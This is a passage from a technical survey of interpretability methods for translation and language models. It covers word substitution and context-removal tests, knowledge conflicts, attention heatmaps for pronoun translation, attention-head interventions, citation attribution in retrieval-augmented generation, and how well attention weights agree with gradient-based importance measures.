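| Templates with natural phrases | 34% | 55% | 62% |
| Natural sentences | 37% | 52% | 63% |

Even the model with the most training data changed its translation of more than a third of the natural sentences when a word was swapped for a synonym. In natural sentences, that model translated the two synonyms alike 85% of the time, so many of the changes were elsewhere in the sentence.

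Dankers and colleagues also read 900 inconsistent pairs of translations from this test and a related one. Only 24% of the changes after synonym swaps involved the synonym. The rest included harmless rephrasings and errors. For example, in a sentence about a king who eats a doughnut, the doughnut was occasionally translated as "ezel" (donkey).

The related test joined two sentences with "and" and changed one noun in the first. This should not affect the translation of the second sentence, but for natural sentences the best-trained model kept that translation the same only 72% of the time. A researcher who took a changed translation as evidence that the model relied on the swapped noun would often be wrong.

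These were fairly small models, and requiring an identical translation is a strict standard. When two wordings are almost equally probable, a tiny shift can make the model choose the other one. Comparing probabilities for one chosen word, as in the animal example, avoids much of this noise. It still makes sense to run several control swaps and check whether the swap of interest has a clearly larger effect.

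### How far back language models look

A language model can be tested on ordinary text, since the next word of the text is the right answer. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, a type of recurrent network common at the time. They trained it normally on newspaper articles or Wikipedia and altered the context only during testing. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability, which is lower for better predictions.

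With the context cut to the last 150 tokens of a newspaper text, or the last 250 of a Wikipedia article, the model's perplexity was within 1% of its full-context value. Shuffling a stretch of 20 tokens made predictions much worse when the stretch came right before the predicted word, but only slightly worse when it was further back. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens away had no effect, but replacing those words with a random passage from the training data made predictions worse. The model was therefore using the distant words but not their order, which suggests that it retained something like the general topic.

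They also removed all nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs more than five tokens back, which raised perplexity by about 65%. Removing the same number of words at random, which also makes the text hard to continue, raised perplexity by only 17%, so most of the 65% increase came from losing those particular words. Removing function words, such as "the" and "of", raised perplexity about as much as removing the same number of words at random.

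Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, ran shuffling tests on two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. He took 30 tokens from the middle of each of 449 documents and revealed increasing amounts of the preceding text, up to 1,024 tokens. At each length, he compared the text in its proper order with the same tokens scrambled. The advantage of proper order per added token fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the distance, and was still positive near 1,000 tokens. With this rate of decline, the text from 100 to 1,000 tokens back contributes about as much in total as the text from 10 to 100 tokens back.

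This comparison scrambles recent words along with old ones, so it doesn't directly contradict the 2018 result. In a second test, which does bear on that result, Barenholtz scrambled only one distant band of tokens and left everything nearer intact. The effect declined faster with distance but stayed positive throughout, so the order of distant words makes some difference to a modern transformer.

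Barenholtz's control shows why simply deleting context can mislead. He made sequences of random tokens, in which earlier tokens carry no useful information about the order of later ones. The models' perplexity still fell as the context got longer, at a rate similar to that for real text. Someone who only shortened the context would have wrongly concluded that the models were using distant structure. The difference between ordered and scrambled context was close to zero, as it should be for random tokens.

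Cutting also changes the length of the text and may change the positions of the remaining tokens. Vakilian and colleagues avoided the second problem by keeping the full text in place and masking the older part. Another option is to shuffle the older words, which keeps the length the same. *Learning from Context* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The chef mixed the dough and put it in the oven". To test the prediction of "oven", it keeps "put it in the" and scrambles the earlier words. But a model could still guess "oven" from "chef" and "dough" in any order. Shuffling measures how much word order matters, and it can miss reliance on the words themselves.

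Researchers also remove context to find out what a new training method has improved. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) reports that one method lowered the average loss on tokens that need long context by 0.0239, in texts of about 32,000 tokens. The model could have simply become better at predicting difficult words from nearby text. With everything older than about 4,000 tokens removed, the improvement was only 0.0092, so about 60% of the original improvement depended on distant context. The same control on government reports was inconclusive.

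### Facts in the prompt against facts in memory

A language model that says Warsaw is the capital of Poland may have got this from the prompt or from its training. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues separated the two sources by swapping names in a passage so that it contradicted what the model had memorised. According to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), models often failed to override the memorised fact.

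More recent models vary a great deal in how often they answer from memory instead of the context. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 of them, with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks what the capital is. Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorised answer 24% of the time on average. The figure was 7% for company headquarters and 58% for official languages. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often (rank correlation 0.53).

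Fouilhé and colleagues also tested the models without the false statement. Several of the smaller ones couldn't name the author of any book in the test. When such a model repeats the false author from the prompt, the context hasn't overridden its memory, because it had no memory of the correct author.

Details that should hardly matter had very large effects. Rewording the question alone could change the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. In another test, Fouilhé and colleagues put unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question. Adding 128 tokens of this filler raised the rate at which a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. In the Ministral-3 family, the same kind of filler lowered the rate by up to 38.8 points. Results from a single prompt template are therefore weak evidence of how much a model relies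 on context in general.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made ten versions of the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles, replacing nearly everything a model could have recognised with invented names, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent by ensuring, for example, that the numbers of injured and dead still added up to the total number of casualties. Nine models then answered the same questions about the real and invented versions.

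Accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points for all nine models on questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the substitutions. Questions whose answers stayed the same in the invented document provide a good control. On these, the change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 1.5, and the fall was statistically significant for only three models.

The models do not seem to have done better with real documents by reciting memorised answers. When they got a reasoning question about an invented document wrong, they gave the answer from the real one only 1.0 to 3.2% of the time. Familiar material seems to help in some less direct way, which Tighidet and colleagues do not establish. The best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 95.7% of all questions correctly with the real documents and 92.3% with the invented ones, so it was evidently using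 the documents most of the time.

Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities rose to about half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. A half-altered document contradicts more of what the model learned in training than a fully invented one does. This complicates minimal swaps, which leave almost everything familiar in place. Their results are easy to interpret when the altered sentence is ordinary, as with the tired animal, but harder when it contradicts a well-known fact.

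### Cues that can replace each other

If a swap has no effect, the model may still have used the word. For example, a French translation of "The nurse finished her shift. She was tired" needs the feminine "fatiguée" for "tired". Either "her" or "She" is enough to settle the gender, so deleting "her" or replacing "She" with a neutral word may change nothing as long as the other pronoun remains. Only a test that alters both would show that the model relied on them.

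In experiments with language models, Khandelwal and colleagues looked at words that had appeared earlier only in the distant context. Removing the earlier occurrence hurt the models' predictions less than removing all the distant text, so the models must have been using other distant words too.

Barenholtz removed one sentence at a time. Within the nearest 32 tokens, about 90% of these removals made the prediction worse. Beyond 500 tokens, the share was 55 to 60%, not far above the 50% that might be expected if the removals had only random effects. Yet the distant text as a whole improved the predictions. Perhaps many sentences each contribute a little, or several contain the same information, so the model can do without any one of them. Removing sentences one at a time can't distinguish between these explanations.

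The direct way to look for joint effects is to test every combination of parts, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Ten sentences allow 1,023 different removals. Hiding random subsets, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did to calibrate their attention scores, requires fewer tests.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The most serious objection to deletion and random replacement is that they produce text of a kind that is rare or absent in the model's training data. The model's output may change because the input is strange, and the researcher will mistake this for reliance on the missing words.

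How much an unnatural input distorts the measured reliance on context depends on the kind of swap. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) reports two ways of testing whether a model follows a passage that contradicts its memory. One replaced the passage with one from another question, so the question and the passage were about different entities. The other changed the entity in both the question and the passage, so that they matched. In three comparisons, the model followed the new information in 90.3%, 73.6% and 59.4% of cases when the entities matched, and in 68.0%, 36.0% and 34.1% when they did not. The unnatural mismatch made the model seem to rely less on its context, whereas random deletions usually exaggerate that reliance.

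Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, reply that researchers should only make the kinds of changes the model saw in training, a condition they call validity. Random tokens, vectors of zeros and arbitrary masks usually fail it, and the measured effect then reflects how the model extrapolates. Their own model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore text in which randomly chosen tokens have been replaced by a mask symbol, so a mask is a familiar sign that a position holds no information. The translator from Fernandes and colleagues meets the condition more simply, because it was trained both with and without context.

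This is a good rule for anyone who can choose how to train the model, but training on altered inputs can change the behaviour under study. When Fernandes and colleagues hid random words of the current sentence during training, the resulting models had a higher CXMI, even though no words were hidden during testing. These models had learned to rely more on the context, so a measurement on one of them may not hold for a model trained in the usual way.

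Khandelwal and colleagues accepted the mismatch because they wanted to know how a normally trained model used its context. They treated the measured losses as upper bounds, since the losses would probably be lower if the model had also trained on damaged text. Both positions are reasonable, but an upper bound can be far too high, as the random-token sequences suggest. For a model that already exists, the best option is usually a replacement that could have occurred in its training data, such as "wide" or "exhausted" but not "Thursday".

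### From the changed word to the changed output

A natural swap with good controls can establish that the model relied on a word, but not how the word affected the output. One reason is that a model reads its own output. In French, "The woman arrived" becomes "la femme est arrivée", where the final "e" marks the feminine. The model could take the gender from the English "woman" or from "femme", which it has just written. If the researcher swaps "woman" for "man" and lets the model translate freely, both words change, so the result doesn't show which one the model used.

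Forcing the model to keep "la femme est" while the source has "man" separates the two, but it makes the input unnatural because the translation contradicts its source. Activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run into another, can locate the difference inside the network more directly. In 2018, Elena Voita and colleagues took the simpler approach of combining substitutions with attention heatmaps and checking whether the two agree.

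## Heatmaps and substitutions combined in pronoun translation

Pronouns suit heatmaps and substitution tests better than most words do, because their translation depends on an earlier word that people can identify. Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, give the example "Have we got her report? Yes, it's in the infirmary already". Here "it" refers to the report, and the French "rapport" is masculine, so the pronoun has to be "il", but an ordinary context-aware translation model wrote "elle". A reader of the heatmap knows which cell to look at, and a researcher who replaces "report" with a feminine noun knows which way the pronoun should change.

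The translated pronoun has to match the gender of the translated noun, and an English noun may have several translations with different genders. A model that receives only the previous English sentence has to infer how that noun was translated, so some studies supply the earlier sentences in both languages.

### A single entrance for the context

In *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018) designed an English-Russian transformer so they could see what information it used from the previous sentence. They trained it on two million examples from film and television subtitles.

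The model encodes the current sentence and the previous one separately, and the two meet only in the encoder's last layer. There, each word $i$ of the current sentence gets two vectors: $s_i$ from ordinary self-attention within its own sentence, and $c_i$ from attention to the previous sentence. A gate mixes them:

$$g_i = \sigma\big(W[s_i, c_i] + b\big), \qquad o_i = g_i \odot s_i + (1-g_i)\odot c_i$$

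The function $\sigma$ turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Where an entry of $g_i$ is 0.9, the result takes 90% of that entry from the current sentence and 10% from the previous one. The decoder is standard and never receives the previous sentence directly, so all information from the context must pass through this one attention layer. A transformer that reads both sentences as one sequence can instead use context at every layer.

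This makes the weights easier to interpret, but they don't include the gate, so a large weight may contribute little when the gate favours the current sentence. They also apply to hidden states, which mix information from the whole previous sentence.

| Model | Context during testing | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 29.46 |
| Ordinary transformer, both sentences as one sequence | Previous sentence | 29.53 |
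| Gated model | Previous sentence | 30.14 |
| The same gated model | Random sentence | 29.69 |
| Gated model built to use the next sentence | Next sentence | 29.31 |

Replacing the previous sentence with a random one amounts to a substitution test on the whole context. This removed 0.45 of the 0.68 points that the gated model had gained over the model without context, so most of the gain depended on the content of the previous sentence. The next sentence should indicate the topic about as well as the previous one, but using it as context brought no gain. Voita and colleagues took this as a first sign that the model was using the context for things like pronouns rather than for the general topic.

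The gains were largest where translating a pronoun required context. When "it" referred to a noun in the previous sentence, BLEU rose by 2.2 points. The gain was 4.8 points when the Russian pronoun was feminine and 4.3 when it was plural, but only 0.3 when it was masculine, because the model without context already tended to choose the masculine.

### What the weights agreed with

Most of the attention to the previous sentence went to the special tokens that mark its start and end. Voita and colleagues suspected that the model attended to these uninformative tokens when the translation required nothing from the context. Later researchers call such tokens attention sinks. For the rest of the analysis, Voita and colleagues averaged the weights over heads and excluded the weight on the two markers and punctuation.

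Among words that occurred at least ten times, "it" had the highest average attention weight on the context, 0.376, followed by "yours", "yes" and "I". Most of the top ten make sense. Russian has different words for "you" depending on number and politeness, and a past-tense verb used with "I" agrees with the speaker's gender, so translating either pronoun may require context. "Yes", "yeah" and "well" are harder to explain. They usually open short sentences, and they dropped out of the top ten when Voita and colleagues excluded the first word of each sentence.

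The model attended more to the context when translating short sentences and words near the start of a sentence. Yet BLEU did not improve disproportionately for short sentences. The word "I" shows a similar mismatch. In 8,205 sentences where "I" referred to something in the previous sentence, BLEU was 30.0 with the context and 30.1 without. The total weight on the context is therefore a poor guide to how much the context helps.

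Which word receives the weight is more informative. Voita and colleagues compared the weights with the output of CoreNLP, a program that links expressions referring to the same thing. They counted an agreement when the word with the largest weight lay within the noun phrase that CoreNLP had linked to the pronoun. The first result was unimpressive, at 69% for "it", which was no better than picking a noun at random. But most of the previous sentences contained only one noun, so a random pick could hardly go wrong. Sentences with more than one noun are a fairer test:

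| Pronoun | Largest attention weight | Last noun | First noun | Random noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it | 58% | 52% | 36% | 40% |
| you | 67% | 29% | 63% | 42% |
| I | 62% | 35% | 56% | 39% |

CoreNLP makes mistakes, so people also checked 500 of the examples with "it". They found that "it" referred to a noun in 79% of them. In those cases, the largest attention weight was on the right noun 72% of the time. CoreNLP chose the right noun 77% of the time, and always choosing the last noun would have been right 54% of the time. Voita and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to work out what pronouns refer to, although nobody had trained it to do so.

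This is much better evidence than a few chosen heatmaps, since it covers many examples and compares the weights with simple rules and human judgments. Still, the 72% is based on the largest weight among the words, excluding two tokens that often had more weight. The substitution test replaced whole sentences, so it can't show that a given pronoun depended on the noun with the largest weight. The agreement may also be specific to this design. Voita and colleagues note that Rachel Bawden's group had seen no increased attention between pronouns and their nouns in a recurrent translator.

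### The words that human translators used

Yin and colleagues asked 20 professional translators to choose between two French translations of an English pronoun and to highlight the words that had helped them most. Their responses form a dataset of 14,000 examples called SCAT. With no earlier sentences, the translators chose correctly 78.4% of the time. The previous English sentence raised this to 90.6%, the previous French sentence to 93.0%, and five previous sentences in each language to 95.9%. Accuracy differed even more depending on whether the text contained the noun the pronoun referred to, from 75.4% without it to 96.0% with it.

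The researchers then trained a transformer that, in each language, reads the current sentence and the five before it as one sequence. For 1,000 SCAT examples, they added up each head's attention from the pronoun to the highlighted words. A head that spread its attention evenly would give these words 0.04. The best encoder head gave them 0.61, the best cross-attention head 0.13, and the best decoder self-attention head 0.10. The model's attention thus matched the translators' choices fairly well on the English side but badly on the French side, where the translators had found more of their clues.

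Even the 0.61 makes agreement look better than it is, because it is the score of the best of many heads. Low agreement doesn't prove that a head was attending to useless words, though, because the translators often highlighted different words from each other. The average overlap between two translators was an F1 score of 0.52, where 1 means identical choices.

Yin and colleagues also trained models to attend to the highlighted words. For SCAT examples, they added a penalty to the training objective that grew as the model's attention diverged from the translators' choices. They trained one model this way from the start and another only after ordinary training. To see what each model relied on, they masked parts of the context and measured how often it preferred the right pronoun:

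| Masked part of the context | Ordinary model | Attention training from the start | Attention training added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Highlighted words | 75.1% | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| About 10% of words, at random | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Everything | 65.3% | 67.1% | 68.7% |

Removing the highlighted words hurt the ordinary model barely more than removing random ones. For the model with attention training added later, removing the highlighted words lowered the score by 31.7 points, compared with 6.3 for random words. That model did even worse without the highlighted words than with no context at all, so the remaining words apparently misled it.

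Here the heatmap and the substitution test changed together. In the model with attention training added later, the best cross-attention head gave the highlighted words 0.63 of its weight, although the penalty did not apply directly to cross-attention. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because training also changed other parameters, and about a fifth of the training batches came from SCAT, which gave both models extra practice with pronouns.

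The improvement was also narrow. When the models translated freely, their F1 score for ambiguous pronouns rose from 0.36 to 0.42 in one model and 0.48 in the other, while the score for other words hardly changed. BLEU rose from 33.5 to 33.9 for the model trained this way from the start and fell to 32.3 for the other. Neither model became significantly better at choosing between the meanings of an ambiguous word, a task for which the translators had used different clues.

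### Forcing a head to look at the noun

A researcher can test a single head by changing its attention weights without changing the input or the rest of the model. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) did this for every head in two transformers, a small English-German model from the OPUS-MT project and the larger, multilingual NLLB-200. Both had been trained further with previous sentences in the two languages. They tested the models on ContraPro and a similar English-French set, in which a model has to prefer the translation with the right pronoun.

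They first measured how much weight each head placed, on average, on words that could help with the pronoun, such as the noun it refers to. They then forced that weight to 0.01 or 0.99 and ran the test again. To give $n$ chosen tokens a total weight of $C$, each of them gets the score

$$\tilde e = \ln\left(\frac{C}{n(1-C)}\sum_{k}\exp(e_k)\right)$$

where the sum runs over all the other tokens, whose scores stay the same. Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the noun is the third, with a weight of 0.09. The exponentials of the other two scores sum to about 10.11. A new score of $\ln(99 \times 10.11) \approx 6.91$ gives the noun a weight of 0.99, and the other two share the remaining 0.01 in their old proportions.

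Accuracy depended most on the weight that one decoder head in the English-German model gave to the noun. Forcing that weight to 0.01 lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and forcing it to 0.99 raised accuracy by more than 5. In the version that used three previous sentences, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 86.3%.

For many other heads, attention weight doesn't match the effect on accuracy. Six cross-attention heads in the same model stood out for the weight they gave the English pronoun, but changing that weight affected accuracy for only two of them. When NLLB-200 translated into French, several encoder heads linked the pronoun to its noun, but none affected accuracy. Other heads barely attended to the noun but improved accuracy when forced to attend to it. One such head in NLLB-200's decoder raised English-German accuracy by 3 points.

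If accuracy drops when the attention weight is forced to 0.01, this shows that the model was relying on the head's attention to that word. A rise in accuracy when the weight is forced to 0.99 shows only that the model could make good use of more attention, though it may never do so on its own. Forcing the weight to 0.99 also takes attention away from every other word, so Mąka and colleagues ignored any losses at that setting.

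They then made some of the improvements permanent by training only the parameters that set one head's attention scores. The largest gain, from 81.5% to 86.4%, was in a version of the English-German model without context, which they tested only on examples with the noun in the same sentence. The versions with one and three previous sentences gained 3.7 and 3.0 points. BLEU barely changed.

The most influential heads were in the decoder's self-attention, which draws on the translation written so far. This seems to conflict with the masking results of Yin and colleagues, whose ordinary model's accuracy fell further without the English context (to 65.5%) than without the French (to 70.6%). The two studies used different models, languages and interventions, so both results may be right, and translation models may differ in whether they rely more on the source text or on the translation so far.

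In 2026, Maka and colleagues extended the method to four language models with up to 9 billion parameters, translating from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. These models have too many heads to force one by one, so they used gradients to estimate how a small increase in each weight would affect the choice between right and wrong translations. They then forced mainly the most promising weights, which cut the computation by more than 96%.

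Some heads improved accuracy for several languages and kinds of word, but high attention still did not guarantee an effect. Permanently changing four settings in a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised its ContraPro accuracy by 1.0 to 2.7 points from 83.1%. The setting that raised accuracy most when forced, by 3.6 points, raised it least after training.

### Finding the dependent words automatically

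All these studies start with a pronoun chosen in advance. PECoRe, a method by Sarti and colleagues, first searches for the output tokens that depend on the context, whether or not they are pronouns.

1. The model translates a sentence with its context. The researchers then feed it the same translation without the context and compare the two sets of probabilities at each token. Tokens with an unusually large difference count as context-dependent.
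2. For each of these tokens, they find out what the model would have written next without the context. After "Sont-", for example, it writes "elles" with the context and "ils" without it. Gradients then show how sensitive the difference between the two cases is to small changes in each context token's vector. The tokens with the highest scores count as the cause.

The first step works best with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities $P$ with the context and $Q$ without it over the whole vocabulary:

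$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

If there are only two candidates and the context raises the probability of "elles" from 0.3 to 0.9, the divergence is about 0.79. In the main evaluation, a token counted as context-dependent if its divergence was at least one standard deviation above the sentence's average.

Sarti and colleagues tested the method on 250 examples from SCAT and 400 handwritten English-French examples, all with human labels for the dependent words and their causes. The divergence did at least as well as measures based only on the probability of the chosen token. A measure of the context's share of the total importance did poorly, much as total attention to context had in the 2018 model.

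For the second step, Sarti and colleagues also tried attention weights in place of gradients, using either the average of all heads or the head that best matched the human labels on each dataset. Gradients were more robust. Using the tokens found in step 1 instead of those that people had labelled hurt the best head's performance more than that of the other methods. They suggest that a head suited to one kind of dependence may fail on others. In practice, nobody would know in advance which head to choose.

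Their results also show why a correct pronoun is weak evidence that a model relies on context. After training with context, their largest OPUS-MT model produced the right pronoun in 83% of the SCAT examples, but it needed the context in only 58%. In the other correct cases, the usual guess, such as a masculine pronoun, happened to be right.

Applied to ordinary Wikipedia text, PECoRe turned up errors that the context had caused:

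- A model translated "they", meaning a king and "Madam Elizabeth", with the feminine "elles". The method traced the choice to a crowd of market women in the previous sentence.
- A rugby score of 26-00 became "26:00". The source of the format was a starting time of 10:00.
- A model that could translate "reindeer" correctly without context wrote "renards" (foxes), because it had already made that mistake in the previous sentence.

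No test set for pronouns would have caught the last two. They also show that relying on context isn't always good for a translation.

Step 1 has stronger support than step 2 because it tests reliance directly, by removing the context and measuring the effect. The scores in step 2 come from small hypothetical changes, and Sarti and colleagues evaluated them by their agreement with human labels. The chosen words are therefore plausible causes, but removing them might not change the output.

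### Which document did the answer come from?

Search systems often add documents to a language model's prompt to help it answer a question, and the model may cite these documents. Testing whether the model used a document it cited is similar to testing whether a translation model used context to choose a pronoun, but on a larger scale. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adapts PECoRe to this task under the name MIRAGE. MIRAGE finds the answer tokens that depend on the documents, traces them to particular words, and cites the documents that contain those words.

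They first tested MIRAGE on 1,144 short answers in five languages, for which people had judged whether each document supported the answer. Its results matched these judgments 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% after they tuned its threshold on 142 labelled examples. A separate 11-billion-parameter model, trained to detect whether one text supports another, reached 84.2% using machine translation.

For longer answers, MIRAGE had an F1 score of 45.6 on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 30.6 for the citations Zephyr wrote itself. The difference was much smaller for Llama 2, at 27.6 against 26.0. There were no human labels, so both methods were scored against the citations chosen by the separate judging model.

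One of Qi and colleagues' examples shows a difficulty with this kind of evaluation. Zephyr wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited a document about using the code to stop a siren that has already gone off. MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count as correct because the document doesn't support the claim. But Zephyr may have based the claim on a misreading of that document, in which case a faithful account of where the claim came from would have to include the document, even though it would make a bad citation.

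Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by fitting a combination of attention weights to the effects of hiding parts of the input. The fitted combination serves the same purpose and can trace an answer to the supplied text or to the model's own earlier reasoning.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) returns to substitution, basing its test on the name swaps that Shayne Longpre and colleagues introduced in 2021 to separate information in a model's input from information learned in training. Like PECoRe, the paper examines the specific token in dispute and finds that doing so matters. It also describes van Dort and Heuss's analysis of an 8-billion-parameter model, which found that a process running alongside the one that produced the answer generated the citations from shallow cues. A citation from such a model can name the right document without being evidence that the answer came from it.

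## Comparing attention weights with other measures of importance

People usually know which earlier word should determine a translation model's choice of pronoun, but for most predictions they don't know which words should matter. When a model classifies a 200-word film review as negative, any of the words may have contributed. Researchers have therefore compared attention weights with measures of importance based on how a model's output responds to changes in its input. If attention weights show which words mattered, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as these measures.

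Jain and Wallace ran the best-known comparison in 2019, as one half of a paper that also tested alternative weights.

### How the rankings are computed

Jain and Wallace used two importance measures. The gradient measure is the size of the change in the output $y$ per unit of change in the input $x_t$ at position $t$, for a very small change. Leave-one-out deletes the word and runs the model again. The word's score is the total variation distance between the two predictions:

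$$g_t = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}\right|, \qquad \Delta_t = \mathrm{TVD}\big(y(x_{-t}),\,y(x)\big)$$

They then computed Kendall's tau between the attention weights and each set of scores. With invented numbers for a four-word review:

| Word | Attention weight | Change when deleted |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| plot | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| dull | 0.55 | 0.40 |

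Four words make six pairs. Four of the pairs have the same order in both columns and two have opposite orders, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, although a small change to a word would normally shift the weights too. They wanted to know how much a word matters when it receives the attention shown in the heatmap. Leave-one-out does not require choosing whether to fix the weights, and its results were similar.

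### Weak agreement in recurrent classifiers

The tasks included judging film reviews (single sentences in SST, whole reviews in IMDB), telling hockey posts from baseball posts (20 Newsgroups), recognising diabetes in hospital records, answering questions about short stories (bAbI), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). The main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. A single attention layer averages its hidden states, and a final layer makes a prediction from the average. For contrast, Jain and Wallace trained a simpler "averaging" encoder, which computes each word's vector from that word alone.

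These are mean values of tau. A range covers the different predicted classes.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| bAbI, two facts needed | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
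| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

For the BiLSTM, the agreement is real but weak. On IMDB, the correlation between attention weights and gradients was statistically significant for at least 99% of the reviews, compared with fewer than 60% of the SST sentences, although tau was about the same. IMDB reviews are roughly nine times as long, and with enough words even a weak correlation is statistically significant.

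The contrast between the encoders points to mixing in the hidden states. For a classifier with output $y = \sigma(\theta \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j h_j)$ and fixed weights $\alpha_j$, the gradient for word $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = \sigma' \sum_j \alpha_j\,\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_t}$$

In the averaging encoder, $h_j$ depends only on word $j$, so the sum reduces to the term for $j = t$. The attention weight $\alpha_t$ is then a factor of the gradient, which guarantees some agreement between the two. In a BiLSTM, every term can contribute, and a word with almost no attention weight can influence the prediction through its neighbours' hidden states. Jain and Wallace suspected that this was why attention weights and gradients agreed less in BiLSTMs.

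In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all hidden states in the text. This average is 1 if all the hidden states point the same way. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets, far above the values for random vectors. When the hidden states are this similar, their weighted average hardly depends on the weights.

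They then trained LSTMs with a penalty on this similarity. On IMDB, the similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy dropped only from 89.5% to 88.5%. The new models' attention weights correlated better with gradient-based measures. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't make the heatmaps of ordinary LSTMs more reliable, since the penalty produces a different model.

### Is low agreement evidence against attention?

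Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth for what a model relied on, and that how strongly attention weights should correlate with them is subjective. They still thought that poor agreement with several measures was a reason for caution.

Kendall's tau counts every pair of words equally, so the order of many irrelevant words can hide agreement about the few that matter. In the invented example, both columns score "dull" far above the other words, yet tau is only 0.33. Jain and Wallace replied that noise from irrelevant words should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. But those two measures generally agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. The noise should also have affected the averaging encoder, but there the correlation between attention and leave-one-out was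 about 0.375 higher than for the BiLSTM.

The second reply is less convincing than the first because, in the averaging encoder, a word's attention weight directly scales its contribution, even if the word is irrelevant. Jain and Wallace left open whether attention and the other measures agree on which few words matter most. Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed much of the rest of Jain and Wallace's paper but found the correlation experiments convincing.

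In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared five newer methods with one another and with attention. On IMDB with a BiLSTM, the five agreed well with one another (tau between 0.56 and 0.94), but attention agreed with them much less (0.20 to 0.25). This finding matches the 2019 result.

With DistilBERT, a small transformer, agreement among the five methods fell sharply. Tau was between 0.07 and 0.14, except for two pairs in which one method builds on the other. Attention combined across layers had a tau of 0.13 to 0.25 with these methods. By this test attention was no worse than the rest, so low agreement with any one of them is weak evidence against attention.

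For one example sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but their average tau was 0.01. Neely and colleagues also doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. If two words together create a contradiction, there may be no fact about which one matters more. They recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to test attention and instead have people check whether explanations fit their intuition for the task. Dropping rank correlation is sound advice, at least for transformers, but checking explanations against intuition would test their plausibility rather than their faithfulness to the model.

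Cohen-Wang and colleagues test importance scores against the effects of hiding random parts of the input, rather than against a second ranking. They also fitted their attention coefficients to such effects. For each altered input, they add up the scores of the parts that remain, then check whether these sums rank the altered inputs in the same order as the model's probabilities for its original output. A method can pass this test without ordering the irrelevant words correctly, because their small scores hardly affect the sums.

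Another solution is to build data in which it is known which words predict the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), researchers altered the grammatical articles in a set of reviews and reassigned the labels, so that some articles correlated with the label and other, very similar ones did not. The first model trained on one such dataset put its attention only on the articles that correlated. This pattern did not hold across ten more training runs, and some models gave uninformative articles more weight than chance would. A heatmap from the first model would therefore have been misleading even about other models trained on the same data.

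### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should use attention for this purpose at all. Most papers in the debate want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, and their intended reader is usually a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input saliency methods exist to answer exactly that question. For a model output $f$ and a word vector $x_i$, they include:

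- **Gradient norm**, $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert$, the length of the gradient.
- **Gradient times input**, $\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$, which also takes the word's actual vector into account.
- **Integrated gradients**, which averages the gradient at $m$ points between a neutral baseline $b$ and the real input: $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\big(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\big)\cdot(x_i - b_i)$.
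- **Occlusion**, the change in $f$ when the word's vector becomes zero. Leave-one-out is a close variant.

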